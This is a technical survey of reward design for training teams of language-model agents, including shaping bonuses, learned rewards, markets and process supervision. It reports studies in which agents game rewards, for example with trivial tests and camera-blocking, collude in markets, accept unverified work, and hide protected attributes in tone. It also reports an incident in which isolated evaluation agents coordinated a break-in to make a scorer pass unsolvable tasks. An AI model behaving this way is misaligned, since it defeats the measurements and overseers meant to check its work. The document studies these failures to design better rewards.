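| Potential that favours matching | to match, 100% of the time |
| Potential that favours mismatching | to take the safe route |
| Ordinary bonus that favours mismatching | to mismatch |

The misleading potential could not make mismatching an equilibrium, but it led the agents to avoid the best equilibrium. They settled on the safe route after about 10,000 rounds, while agents without a bonus took 29,000 to settle. Fast, stable learning therefore does not show that a bonus has helped.

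The ordinary bonus gave 10 for entering the risky route and 30 for a mismatch, and did not subtract either amount later. The total reward was therefore 10 + 10 = 20 for matching and 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 for mismatching, so the agents learned to mismatch, which was the wrong behavior.

If all agents share one team reward and one potential, the best joint behaviour also remains the best, although the agents may not find it. In a pipeline, each agent also has to receive every bonus and deduction, including those that come after its last turn. If the training program adds up only the rewards from an agent's own turns, the Data Engineer keeps its 0.3 for the three files, and the same amount is deducted from the Analyst, who acts last.

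### What fading out the bonuses achieves

Kimi's two bonuses don't have the form that the theorem requires. An orchestrator that launches ten subagents keeps the bonus for them, so two attempts with equally good answers can earn different totals. A bonus that cancelled out over an attempt would have had no effect, because the Kimi Team's algorithm compares whole attempts at the same prompt. The designers therefore had to change the orchestrator's goal temporarily to break its habit of working alone.

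Fading the weights to zero restores the original goal, but no theorem guarantees that the orchestrator's behaviour will adjust to it. Suppose that on some tasks delegation never succeeds more than 50% of the time, while working alone succeeds 60% of the time. After the bonuses end, the orchestrator can discover that working alone is better only if it still sometimes does so, and by then it may have almost stopped. Fading too early has the opposite risk. If delegation has only reached 55% when the bonuses end, the collapse can begin again. The right schedule depends on how fast the orchestrator improves, and Zhang notes that the Kimi Team has not disclosed the one it used.

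The effect of reducing a bonus's weight also depends on the algorithm. The Kimi Team's version subtracts the group's average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a bonus with a hundredth of its original weight has a hundredth of its original effect. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, so in groups whose attempts all get the same task score, the bonuses would keep their full influence until their weight reached exactly zero. The same division magnifies the small token penalty in *s3*.

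A designer could also fade out a potential-based bonus. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the earlier proofs assume fixed potentials. Changing the bonus's weight between attempts is harmless because the terms still cancel within each attempt. If the potentials change during an attempt, the terms cancel only if the program subtracts the same number when the agent leaves a state as it added when the agent arrived.

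### Alternating between thrift and accuracy

Fading out a bonus makes sense when it is only a temporary aid, but developers want the finished model to be economical with tokens. The Kimi Team found that models trained under a strict token budget learned to cut their reasoning short and could not make good use of a larger budget later.

Its remedy, called Toggle, switches between two rewards at regular intervals. In one phase, the model receives the normal reward and can write up to the general limit. In the other, a correct answer receives no reward if it exceeds the problem's token budget and the model already solves that problem at a rate above a set threshold. The budget is based on the lengths of the model's correct answers at the start of training.

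Suppose the threshold is 50%. If three of eight attempts at a problem succeed, all three earn the full reward regardless of length. If six succeed and two of those exceed the budget, only the other four earn the reward. The reward therefore favors brevity only on problems that the model can mostly solve.

In tests on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, Toggle reduced output by 25–30% with almost no loss of accuracy. These tests involved a single model. In a team, a short message can save tokens for the agent that writes it but make the agent that reads it use more, so a token budget for each agent might not reduce the team's total.

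### Rewards for persuading and being persuaded

In debates, designers can also reward how agents change their own answers and influence those of others. In *MAPoRL2*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained small models to debate school mathematics problems and questions about whether one statement follows from another. A separate verifier model estimated the probability that each answer was right. An agent's reward for a turn combined the verifier's score for its own answer with the average scores of all agents in later turns.

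To this the researchers added four incentives:

- $\alpha_1$ rewards an agent for moving from a wrong answer to a right one when most of the others are right, and penalizes the reverse move.
- $\alpha_0$ does the same when most of the others are wrong.
- $\beta_1$ rewards a right answer if the majority then moves from wrong to right, and penalizes it if the majority moves from right to wrong.
- $\beta_0$ does the same for a wrong answer, on the theory that a wrong answer can contain a useful idea.

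If $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are equal, they reward the change in whether the agent is right, which is a difference of potentials. An agent then cannot increase its total reward by switching back and forth, because each loss cancels a gain. With $\alpha_0 = 0$ and $\alpha_1 = 2$, an agent could lose nothing for abandoning a right answer while the majority was wrong, then gain 2 for returning to it once the majority was right. Park and colleagues tested these values only in two-turn debates, which allow only one revision.

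The $\beta$ incentives are harder to justify, because the majority's answer may change for reasons unrelated to the agent's answer. It is therefore useful to test training without them, and Park and colleagues did so by comparing training with the incentives to training with all four set to zero.

Setting $\alpha_1$ to 2 made agents less likely to abandon a right answer that the majority shared (2.7% of cases instead of 5.3%), but also slightly less likely to adopt a right answer from the majority (21.9% instead of 22.9%). Setting $\alpha_0$ to 2 raised the net share of corrections against a wrong majority from 6.6% to 6.8%. The two $\beta$ incentives changed the corresponding figures for the majority by less than 0.3 percentage points.

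In three-turn debates, the incentives together improved accuracy only modestly. Training the agents together on the verifier's scores had a larger effect. On the mathematics problems, untrained agents gained about 1 point in the second turn and lost 5 in the third, while trained agents gained 12 in the second and 1 in the third. Supervised training on the best 10% of recorded debates lowered accuracy by 11 points in each of these turns.

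Zhang noticed that methods with many added reward terms tend to report smaller gains over their own baselines than methods with few, and the modest effect of the incentives fits this pattern. Zhang offers it only as a hypothesis because the methods differ in tasks and baselines. The puzzle experiments of Zhao and colleagues, where a simpler reward did nearly as well, also fit the pattern.

### A cooperation bonus inside a team reward

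A reward shared equally by all agents can still be mostly hand-designed. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) introduced MAGRPO, a variant of GRPO that gives all agents the same advantage, in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that a joint reward lets agents specialise "without complex prompt or reward engineering", but the joint reward in their programming experiments has four parts.

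One agent writes a helper function and another writes the main function, without seeing each other's work. The team earns points in this order:

1. Both functions are present and properly defined.
2. The code follows Python's syntax.
3. The program passes unit tests, with more points for passing more of them.
4. The main function makes proper use of the helper.

The team earns points at one level only if it has met the requirements of the earlier levels, so it gets no cooperation bonus for a program with a syntax error. This prevents one kind of exploitation, but a working program can still contain a pointless helper.

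That happened on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems. Many are too simple to divide, and the pairs increasingly wrote a main function that merely wrapped the helper. Liu, Liang and colleagues kept the bonus unchanged and put together a second set of problems, CoopHumanEval, in which the work divides naturally.

| Team or model | Tests passed, HumanEval | Cooperation score, HumanEval | Tests passed, CoopHumanEval | Cooperation score, CoopHumanEval |
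|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained model, 7 billion parameters | 65.6% | – | 66.7% | – |
| Two untrained models, 3 billion each | 42.5% | 22.7% | 40.1% | 24.0% |
| Trained pair, one turn | 61.6% | 83.4% | 71.2% | 83.7% |
| Trained pair, several turns with error reports | 68.4% | 84.9% | 75.0% | 86.3% |

On HumanEval, training nearly quadrupled the one-turn pair's cooperation score, but the pair still passed fewer tests than the single model. The pair's overall score rose from 53.9% to 83.7%, which overstates the improvement in the programs because the score includes the cooperation bonus. On problems suited to two programmers, the pair did better than the single model. Both comparisons fit the idea that cooperation is worth rewarding only where the task needs it, but the bonus doesn't depend on whether the task needs cooperation.

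The main results don't include a pair trained without the bonus. The bonus may have taught the agents to rely on each other sooner, or the test results alone might have been enough.

The same researchers also trained pairs of agents to summarize Reddit posts, with one agent writing a short version and the other a longer one. Summaries can't be run and tested like code, so the reward combined three measures: the lengths of the two texts, the overlap in their vocabulary, and the use of transition words, with each additional transition word adding less. The trained pair scored 94.5% on this combined reward, compared with 36.7% for a larger single model that had only received instructions.

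Liu, Liang and colleagues describe the measures as simple approximations. None of them compares the summaries with the post, so a fluent pair of summaries that misreported the post could get the maximum score.

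## Replacing hand-designed rewards with learned ones

A person who writes a reward by hand decides which behaviour earns points and how many. A learning system can make some of those decisions, but somebody still has to give it a goal, so the human choices may simply move into a prompt, a judge's instructions or the rules of a market. A learned reward also needs an independent check, such as a program that checks `submission.csv`, whose result agents cannot change just by scoring well on the learned reward. Without such a check, the agents and the reward can drift together towards behaviour that nobody wanted.

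### Reward code written from a description

Su, Sun and Yu argued in *The End of Reward Engineering* (January 2026) that hand-written rewards for teams are "becoming obsolete". In their proposal, a developer describes the goal in ordinary language, and a language model writes a program to compute the reward. The model then revises the program after observing how the agents behave.

In EUREKA, GPT-4 received a simulator's source code and a task description, wrote a reward function, and improved it using feedback from training. Its rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks. In CARD, another system, the language model also judges whether the resulting behaviour matches the description, so no person has to review each revision.

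Su and colleagues acknowledge that these results mostly concern single agents. They also cite DeepSeek-R1, but its main reward came from checking final answers, so it supports end-to-end rewards rather than reward terms written by a model. They propose five experiments, including one that compares model-written and expert-written rewards for teams, but report no results from them.

They concede several other problems:

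- A model can write a plausible reward that encourages dangerous behaviour.
- "Agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, staying out of each other's way or actively helping, and different models may turn it into very different rewards.
- Frequent revisions can make training unstable.
- Demonstrations typically involve two to ten agents, and dividing credit remains hard even when the goal is in words.

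For the near future, they expect engineers to refine the rewards that models draft.

In the data-science pipeline, a language model might well write the same reward terms as a person, such as a bonus for each saved file, and leave the same loopholes. The model speeds up writing and revising a reward, but people still choose the description and the measure of success. EUREKA's comparison with experts depended on a measure that was separate from both reward functions. CARD has a weaker check because a language model both writes the reward and judges the behaviour.

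### Ranking what each agent did

A language model can also compare situations instead of writing code. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) used such comparisons to give each team member its own reward. The agents were small networks, rather than language models, and acted in simple simulated worlds. In one, two agents must operate two switches to unlock a door.

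1. The researchers collect pairs of situations from before and after a move.
2. They describe each pair from one agent's point of view, and a language model decides whether that agent's action helped the team.
3. A scoring function $\sigma_i$ learns to give the preferred situation a higher score.
4. During training, agent $i$ earns the change in its score, $r_i = \sigma_i(s') - \sigma_i(s)$, where $s$ is the situation before the move and $s'$ the one after it.

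One agent can therefore earn a positive reward for a step in which its teammate earns a negative one. Asking the model the same question several times reduces the effect of uncertain judgements. If it picks the later situation in three of four answers, the best-fitting difference between the two situations' scores is log 3 ≈ 1.10. If its answers split evenly, the difference is zero and the agent learns nothing from that comparison.

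The reward has almost the same form as a potential-based bonus, except that an agent that stays still always receives zero. If a teammate's move lowers an idle agent's score by 1, the idle agent loses nothing, but it can then earn 1 by moving to restore the score. The guarantee that potential-based bonuses leave the best behaviour unchanged therefore doesn't fully apply.

Agents trained with GPT-4o's rankings learned the switch task faster than agents trained with a team reward or hand-written individual rewards. Agents trained with Llama 3.1 8B's rankings did not learn useful behaviour on that task. In a simulated rescue, GPT-4o's rankings worked slightly better than a fixed human rule, which always put important rubble first, even when an agent was already next to a less important piece. In a third task, where five pistons push a ball, GPT-4o had more trouble with the physics than either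 Llama model.

Each result averages only three short training runs. Lin and colleagues note that two older methods for dividing team rewards learned much faster after a few hundred thousand steps. The experiments therefore show faster early learning but don't establish better final performance.

The researchers also moved much of the design into the prompt. For the rescue task, they wrote that one agent should first help victims whose path was clear while the other removed rubble, which nearly describes the solution. The team's reward affects the model's rankings only indirectly, by helping the researchers describe the goal, and the rankings don't change if the trained agents fail. Repeating the question catches inconsistent answers, but not an error about physics that the model makes every time.

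### An agent that scores itself

A fixed judge may also fit the agents less well as they change. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Self-Guide, in which a single agent judges its own steps. Before each action, the model labels its latest step as positive, neutral or negative and gives a short reason. It then uses this guidance when choosing the next action.

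During training, the labels are worth +0.1, 0 and −0.1, and the total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{env}} + \lambda \sum_t r_t$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the reward for the task, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, $r_t$ is the value of the label at step $t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the labels.

The model could learn to label its own steps as positive whether or not they deserve it, because training changes how it writes labels as well as how it acts. ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, allows up to 50 steps. If labels counted at full weight, a failed attempt with 50 positive labels would earn 5, while a success in ten steps, all labelled positive, would earn only 2.

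Over 100 training updates, the weight is therefore zero for the first 40, rises to 1 by update 50, stays there until update 70, and falls back towards zero by update 80. The agent first learns to write guidance that helps it act, then earns rewards from that guidance, and finishes training mainly on the task reward. Kimi K2.5's training similarly ended without its bonuses.

The timing made a large difference for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the simulated shop WebShop:

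| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO with the task reward only | 32.0% |
| Guidance, with its reward at full weight from the start | 39.7% |
| Guidance, but no reward for it | 49.2% |
| Guidance, with a reward that starts later but never fades | 53.2% |
| Guidance, with the full schedule | 56.3% |

Across three models and three tests, the full method raised the success rate by an average of 12.3 percentage points over GRPO. About two thirds of that gain (8.2 points) came from having the agent reflect by writing guidance before acting, and the other 4.1 points came from also rewarding the guidance.

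The schedule sets the weight by the number of updates alone, without measuring whether the labels have become accurate, though Wang, Wu and colleagues describe it as trust that follows competence. People also choose the rating instructions and the value of each label. The task reward anchors training, but its influence is weakest in the middle, when the labels can outweigh it.

In a team, self-assessment would have another weakness. A Data Engineer agent might label its step positive after saving the two training files because it has no information that the Analyst needs a third.

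### Models that reward one another

When no program can check the final answer to a question, one substitute is to sample many answers from a model and reward those that match the most common one. Pan, Yan and colleagues warn in *CoVerRL* that this method risks a "consensus trap", in which the model's answers become more alike and it grows confident in mistakes it makes consistently.

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, August 2026) trains each model on votes from another model. Two models each write 12 answers to a question. Each answer from the first model earns 1 if it matches the second model's most common answer and 0 otherwise, and the second model's answers are scored against the first's in the same way. The models share no weights and exchange no messages. Co-RL replaces only the answer key for the final result, so it doesn't reward intermediate steps.

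The theory behind it considers one question at a time and treats all wrong answers as the same. A model that learns from its own votes ends up right if its initial chance of answering correctly is above one half. Two models that learn from each other both end up right if their initial chances add up to more than 1, and both end up wrong if they add up to less.

| Initial chances of a right answer | Each learns from its own votes | They learn from each other |
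|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | one right, one wrong | both right |
| 0.7 and 0.2 | one right, one wrong | both wrong |

Yang, Bian and colleagues emphasise cases like the first, but the second follows from the same theorem. If every combination of initial chances were equally common, learning from each other would give no higher average accuracy than learning alone. In practice, however, wrong answers usually differ from one another, so the right answer can get the most votes with less than half of the total.

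The method depends on the models making different mistakes, since otherwise each would confirm the other's errors. On 500 mathematics problems, exactly one of two models was right 29% to 33% of the time when they came from different families, such as Qwen and Llama. For two models from the same family, or two samples from one model, the figure was 19% to 25%. The researchers increased the diversity further by training one model on reworded questions. But disagreement alone isn't useful, because a model that guesses at random also disagrees often.

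The version with different families and reworded questions achieved these average scores on seven tests of mathematics, programming and science:

| Model | Untrained | Own votes | Co-RL | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

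Co-RL's lead over training on correct answers is at most 1.9 points, and the reworded questions may account for some of it, so the result does not show that another model's votes are better than an answer key. The evidence that Co-RL makes training more stable is stronger. By the end of training, the two larger models scored about 22 points higher on MATH-500 with Co-RL than when they learned from their own votes.

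Training alongside a weaker model can also help. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% when it trained with the 3B model, compared with 55.8% when the 3B model supplied rewards without learning.

People still choose the models, the questions and a format that lets a program compare answers. Voting is of little use for the Data Engineer's cleaned table, because two good versions may differ in many details. Only the models' initial knowledge and the differences between their errors tie the rewards to correct answers. If both models converge on the same wrong answer, each receives the full reward and nothing in the training signal reveals the mistake.

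### Paying for the right to act

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) assigns credit through payments between agents that share one language model but have different instructions. The economy determines which instructions survive, while the model's weights never change. An earlier paper, *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023), used the same name for such an economy and traced the idea of paying one's predecessors to learning algorithms of the 1980s.

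At each step of a task:

1. Every agent checks its wake-up condition, which describes when it should offer to act.
2. The agent with the highest bid among those that wake takes the next action.
3. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The first agent pays the "house", so that money leaves the economy.
4. The agent that acts last collects the reward for the final result.

Agents also pay rent from time to time, and the system removes those that run out of money. It creates new agents by varying the instructions of rich agents and correcting the instructions of failed ones.

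Suppose the data-science pipeline works this way, with a reward of 1 for a good submission and bids of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Agent | Pays | Receives after a success | Profit after a success | Profit if the test file is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Engineer | 0.2 to the house | 0.5 from the Modeler | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Modeler | 0.5 to the Data Engineer | 0.8 from the Analyst | +0.3 | +0.3 |
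| Analyst | 0.8 to the Modeler | 1 from the task | +0.2 | −0.8 |

The payments reward everyone who contributed to a success, but after a failure the Data Engineer still profits from its mistake and the Analyst bears the loss.

Losses reach earlier agents only as later agents become more careful about when to act. After enough losses, the Analyst goes bankrupt, and its replacement may act only when the test file exists. If the file is missing, the Modeler then pays 0.5 and receives nothing. Once a new Modeler also acts only when the file exists, the Data Engineer pays 0.2 and receives nothing. It may therefore take many failures and two replacements before the Data Engineer, which caused the problem, loses any money.

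*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article from the developers' institute, describes agents that estimate how well they suit a task and bid accordingly. In the system that Qi and colleagues tested, each new agent instead receives a permanent bid slightly above the highest competing bid, and only the wake-up condition responds to the situation. The researchers also tried bids written by a language model, but the fixed rule worked best.

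Learning the bids can introduce a different error. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) compares an agent's latest profit with its average past profit. Suppose an agent used to earn 0.3 per win but now earns only 0.1 because competition is stronger. PPO treats the win as 0.2 below average and lowers the bid, even though the agent must bid higher to keep winning.

Qi and colleagues also prove that a reward for the final result is enough, provided that the auction already chooses an agent close to the best available at every point. This is a strong condition. If each of ten choices lowers the expected reward by at most 0.02, the whole task loses at most 0.2. The theorem shows that a well-organised market needs no intermediate rewards to perform well, but not how many attempts a market needs to become well organised.

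The headline results are also stronger than the average ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems, agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in the best run, but the mean was 43.9%. The same model without those limits scored 51.9%.

On a 20-question financial research test, the full system averaged 52.5%. Removing the auction reduced the average to 48.0%, a difference of less than one question. Removing the process that corrects failed agents reduced it to 26.0%, and removing the one that varies successful agents reduced it to 33.5%. Rewriting the instructions therefore seems to have mattered much more than the auction.

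People still choose the starting roles, the rent, the size of the reward and the rule for setting bids. On MATH, multiplying the rent by ten lowered the mean from 43.9% to 41.8%, and cutting the reward to a fifth lowered it to 39.0%. John reports that one of the developers wants future agents to propose changes to the rules.

The final reward strongly constrains the agents because, apart from the money that new agents start with, it is the only money that enters from outside. An agent that costs more than it earns eventually goes bankrupt. Collusion is harder to prevent, since payments within a group cancel out. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that a group can survive, or even become a monopoly, if it doesn't lose money in its dealings with everyone else.

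### Training the coach

Developers could also train a coach on whether its scores improve the team's final results. Li and colleagues used a fixed coach instead. They describe their method as reducing team training to "crafting an effective LLM coach" and giving it the right information. Much of the reward design therefore remains in the coach's instructions.

The simplest approach would be to train the coach to predict the final result from the work so far, which would make it another learned value estimate. A more ambitious one would be to train a team on the coach's scores for a while and reward the coach for the team's improvement. The coach would then get no reward if its scores rose while the team stopped improving.

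This would take a lot of computing time, because evaluating each coach would require training a team. The coached runs in mathematics took 8 to 12 hours each, so testing 100 versions of a coach with one full run each would take 800 to 1,200 hours. Shorter runs would make the improvements smaller and harder to detect. Developers would need about 800 test attempts per team for the difference between a 50% and a 55% success rate to equal two standard errors.

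People would still choose what the coach sees, how long to train a team before judging the coach, and which test defines success. The coach would learn to reward only behaviour that improves the score on that test.

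## Rewarding how the work is done

A team trained only on its final results may learn to produce right answers by a method its users would reject. This matters in medicine, for example, because clinicians need to check the evidence behind a conclusion before they rely on it.

### Right conclusions without the evidence

In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026) trained a team of agents to judge whether a gene causes a particular disease. Experts make these judgements for the ClinGen database. Following its written procedure, they sort published experiments into six categories, such as animal models, and choose one of five classifications, from "Definitive" to "No Known Disease Relationship".

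The team's supervisor reads the abstracts of the relevant articles and decides which subagents should examine which article. Each of the six subagents looks for one category of evidence in the full text. The supervisor makes all its subagent calls at once, reads the reports and chooses a classification. Only the supervisor was trained, using GRPO. To save computation, the training program gave it the correct evidence from the database instead of running the subagents.

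Lee and colleagues compared two rewards:

- The outcome-only reward is 4 for the right classification, minus 2 for each place by which the answer misses it on the five-point scale.
- The hybrid reward gives equal weight to the classification and to the choice of calls.

The score for the calls is based on F1, which is twice the number of correct calls divided by the sum of calls made and calls needed. If a case needs two calls and the supervisor makes three, one of them correct, F1 is 2/5 = 0.4. The program cubes F1 and rescales the result to run from −4 to 4, which gives about −3.5 here. The score is positive only when F1 exceeds 0.79, so a half-right selection gets a negative score.

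The 220 test cases came from expert panels whose cases the supervisor had not seen in training.

| Model | Training | Right classification | Exactly the right calls | Exactly the right evidence | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | none | 31.4% | 18.6% | 1.4% | 0.353 |
| | outcome only | 78.6% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 0.184 |
| | hybrid | 75.0% | 39.5% | 29.1% | 0.501 |
| Qwen3-4B | none | 19.5% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 0.417 |
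| | outcome only | 73.2% | 8.2% | 4.5% | 0.392 |
| | hybrid | 73.2% | 45.5% | 29.1% | 0.520 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 21.8% | 13.2% | 9.5% | 0.469 |
| | outcome only | 70.5% | 12.7% | 7.7% | 0.396 |
| | hybrid | 71.8% | 45.9% | 32.7% | 0.542 |

Outcome-only training more than doubled the smallest model's accuracy, but the model became worse at choosing subagents and its evidence F1 nearly halved. However, its share of fully correct evidence records rose from 1.4% to 10.9%.

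The hybrid reward greatly improved the choice of calls and the evidence, though the evidence was still complete and correct in less than a third of cases. Accuracy fell little or not at all. Out of 220 classifications, the smallest model got eight fewer right, the middle one got the same number right, and the largest got three more. These differences could easily be due to chance.

Training may mostly have taught the supervisor which classifications are common, or how to guess them from an abstract, which would explain how it found the right classification without the right evidence. The experimental evidence doesn't fully determine the classification, because ClinGen's experts also consider genetic evidence, which this system leaves out. The smallest model also scored highest after outcome-only training, and two much larger untrained models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, scored only about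 20%.

Guessing is easier when there are few possible answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that in mathematics, models rarely reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, but they often did so when choosing the better of two responses.

### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. It tested a model with 70 billion parameters on primary-school math problems. To separate wrong answers from wrong reasoning, it measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with the right answer, how often human annotators found a wrong step.

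One version of the model learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Their final answers were wrong about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%). But among solutions with right answers, 19.8% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. These last two figures are uncertain because annotators often disagreed. The first would be 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if one was enough.

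Some of the mistakes were little more than nonsensical wording. One solution correctly calculated that Tyrion uses 12 face masks in two days, but its working included the phrase "goes out 6 face masks every day". A pupil trying to follow the explanation would notice this mistake, even though a grader who checks only the number would miss it.

Final results could still help to correct the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed more often with human judgements of the steps (85%) than with the final results it was trained on (77%). Training the solver on this model's scores, instead of directly on right answers, reduced the share of right-answer solutions that contained wrong steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the reward model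 than working out the answer, and caution that this may not hold outside mathematics.

Later work explains when a reward for the answer alone improves reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, suppose that sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with probability $\beta$. If a share $p$ of attempts reason soundly, then in a large group the average GRPO advantages are

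$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With $p = 0.3$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, these are about +1.00 and −0.43, so training favours sound reasoning without ever inspecting it. If flawed reasoning succeeds just as often, both advantages are zero. A supervisor that can guess a classification from the abstract as reliably as it can work one out has no reason to call the right subagents.

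In mathematics the condition usually holds. Wen and colleagues tested models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, and counted a solution only if the answer was right and a judge model accepted the reasoning. A model trained on answers alone clearly beat its untrained version. But when they repeated the training, a substantial share of solutions to the easier training problems still contained flawed reasoning after 180 training steps of 16 updates each, although nearly all the answers were right.

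*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge solutions, rewarding only the final verdict. The models became better at finding the first faulty step, but the gains were smaller and less consistent on agent tasks than in mathematics. An agent can fail because it omitted an action or gathered too little evidence, in which case no single step is clearly wrong.

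Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning short at different points and measured how much the answer changed. They also checked whether another model reached the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and question together. After outcome-only training on 40 kinds of puzzle, the first measure had fallen on 19 and the second on 17. On puzzles where both measures ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well.

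Adding either measure to the reward made the reasoning more informative while accuracy stayed similar. A model could have raised its score on the second measure by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues tested a stricter version that removed such copies, and the improvement remained.

### Approving steps instead of rewarding distant results

Safety researchers worry more about an agent that gets a high score by interfering with the measurement. In an example from Uesato and colleagues, an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action by itself, the assistant gains nothing from the later change in its users' preferences.

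Teams of agents can also interfere with how they are measured. In July 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an independent investigation found the agents were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to pass tasks that could not be solved.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the argument for judging individual steps into a training method, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits step $i$ with its own reward and all later ones. MONA credits it with its own reward and an approval score $q_i$, an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be:

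$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + q_i$$

The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose value the overseer can foresee. If a step sets up a trick that raises the reward three steps later, the agent gets no extra reward for the setup step, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick.

In the main experiment, a Gemini model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. In the first step, it earned a reward for writing valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. In the second, it earned a reward for passing those tests. If the task is to recognise prime numbers, for example, ten tests that use only primes are all correct, but a program that always answers "yes" passes them all.

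Ordinary training taught the model this kind of trick. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, more thorough tests. MONA produced a lower measured reward but better programs. Both methods had ten training runs each and used the same rewards, including one for the quality of the model's own tests, so adding a process reward had not been enough. The improvement came from no longer crediting those tests with the success of the later program.

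Approval must not depend on what happened after the step, which rules out many ways of computing intermediate rewards, including scores from restarts or from a critic trained on final results. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a model to summarise loan applications, where using the applicant's nationality raised the reward. When approval came from letting a frozen model finish the task, the summariser learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary.

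The drawback is that the agent cannot learn good plans that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues mention "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Writing in January 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose failures they considered limited and mostly detectable. They intend it for much more capable systems.

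Approval also has to be good enough to learn from. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. Ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of attempts, while MONA with perfect approval led to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. With approval from a learned model, the best agent never cheated, but it showed the intended behaviour in only 11.9% of attempts. It had little opportunity to cheat because it rarely completed the task, and it was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments.

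### Process rewards in teams

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA only on single models, and Heath notes that nobody knows whether the results carry over to several agents. The coach that Li and colleagues used for their pipelines looks similar, but it sees the output of each action, and the training program also credits an action with the agent's later scores.

In principle, the method suits a pipeline. Suppose developers scored the data-science team on validation cases that the Data Engineer had selected. A team reward would encourage the Data Engineer to pick easy cases. Under MONA, its reward would depend on whether an overseer considered the selection representative, regardless of how well the Analyst later did. But the team probably could no longer discover a division of labour that the overseer hadn't thought of.

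*PROVE* comes closest to a test with several agents. In each of ten episodes, two copies of Qwen3.6-27B both complete a task and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the partner's complete work log. But the logs are thousands of characters long and each agent can send only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject.

After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the quality of the work. The partner's work is correct 87% of the time, so accepting it unread earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earns 1.3. The agents wrote notes to themselves about this feedback and soon relaxed the rule. Before training, both agents accepted the work without the evidence in 65.0% of episodes.

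A penalty for accepting faulty work would have to be large to reverse this incentive. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the extra penalty has to exceed

$$\frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the partner is right. That is about 11 for $p = 0.87$ and 36 for $p = 0.95$, so the better the agents are at their tasks, the larger the penalty has to be.

Luo and colleagues instead based the reward on the evidence. Without the log, an agent received 0 for rejecting the work and −1 for accepting it, whether or not the work was right. With the log, it received 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. A program checked whether the log had arrived, so no language model judge was needed. The agents also received a separate reward for solving their own tasks, because training without it lowered their success.

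After training, both agents accepted work without evidence in 1.0% of episodes, and task success did not detectably change. The agents had not learned to reject everything, since in a version where the log could be sent, the share of verdicts in which an agent had the log and accepted the work rose from 40.5% to 50.5%.

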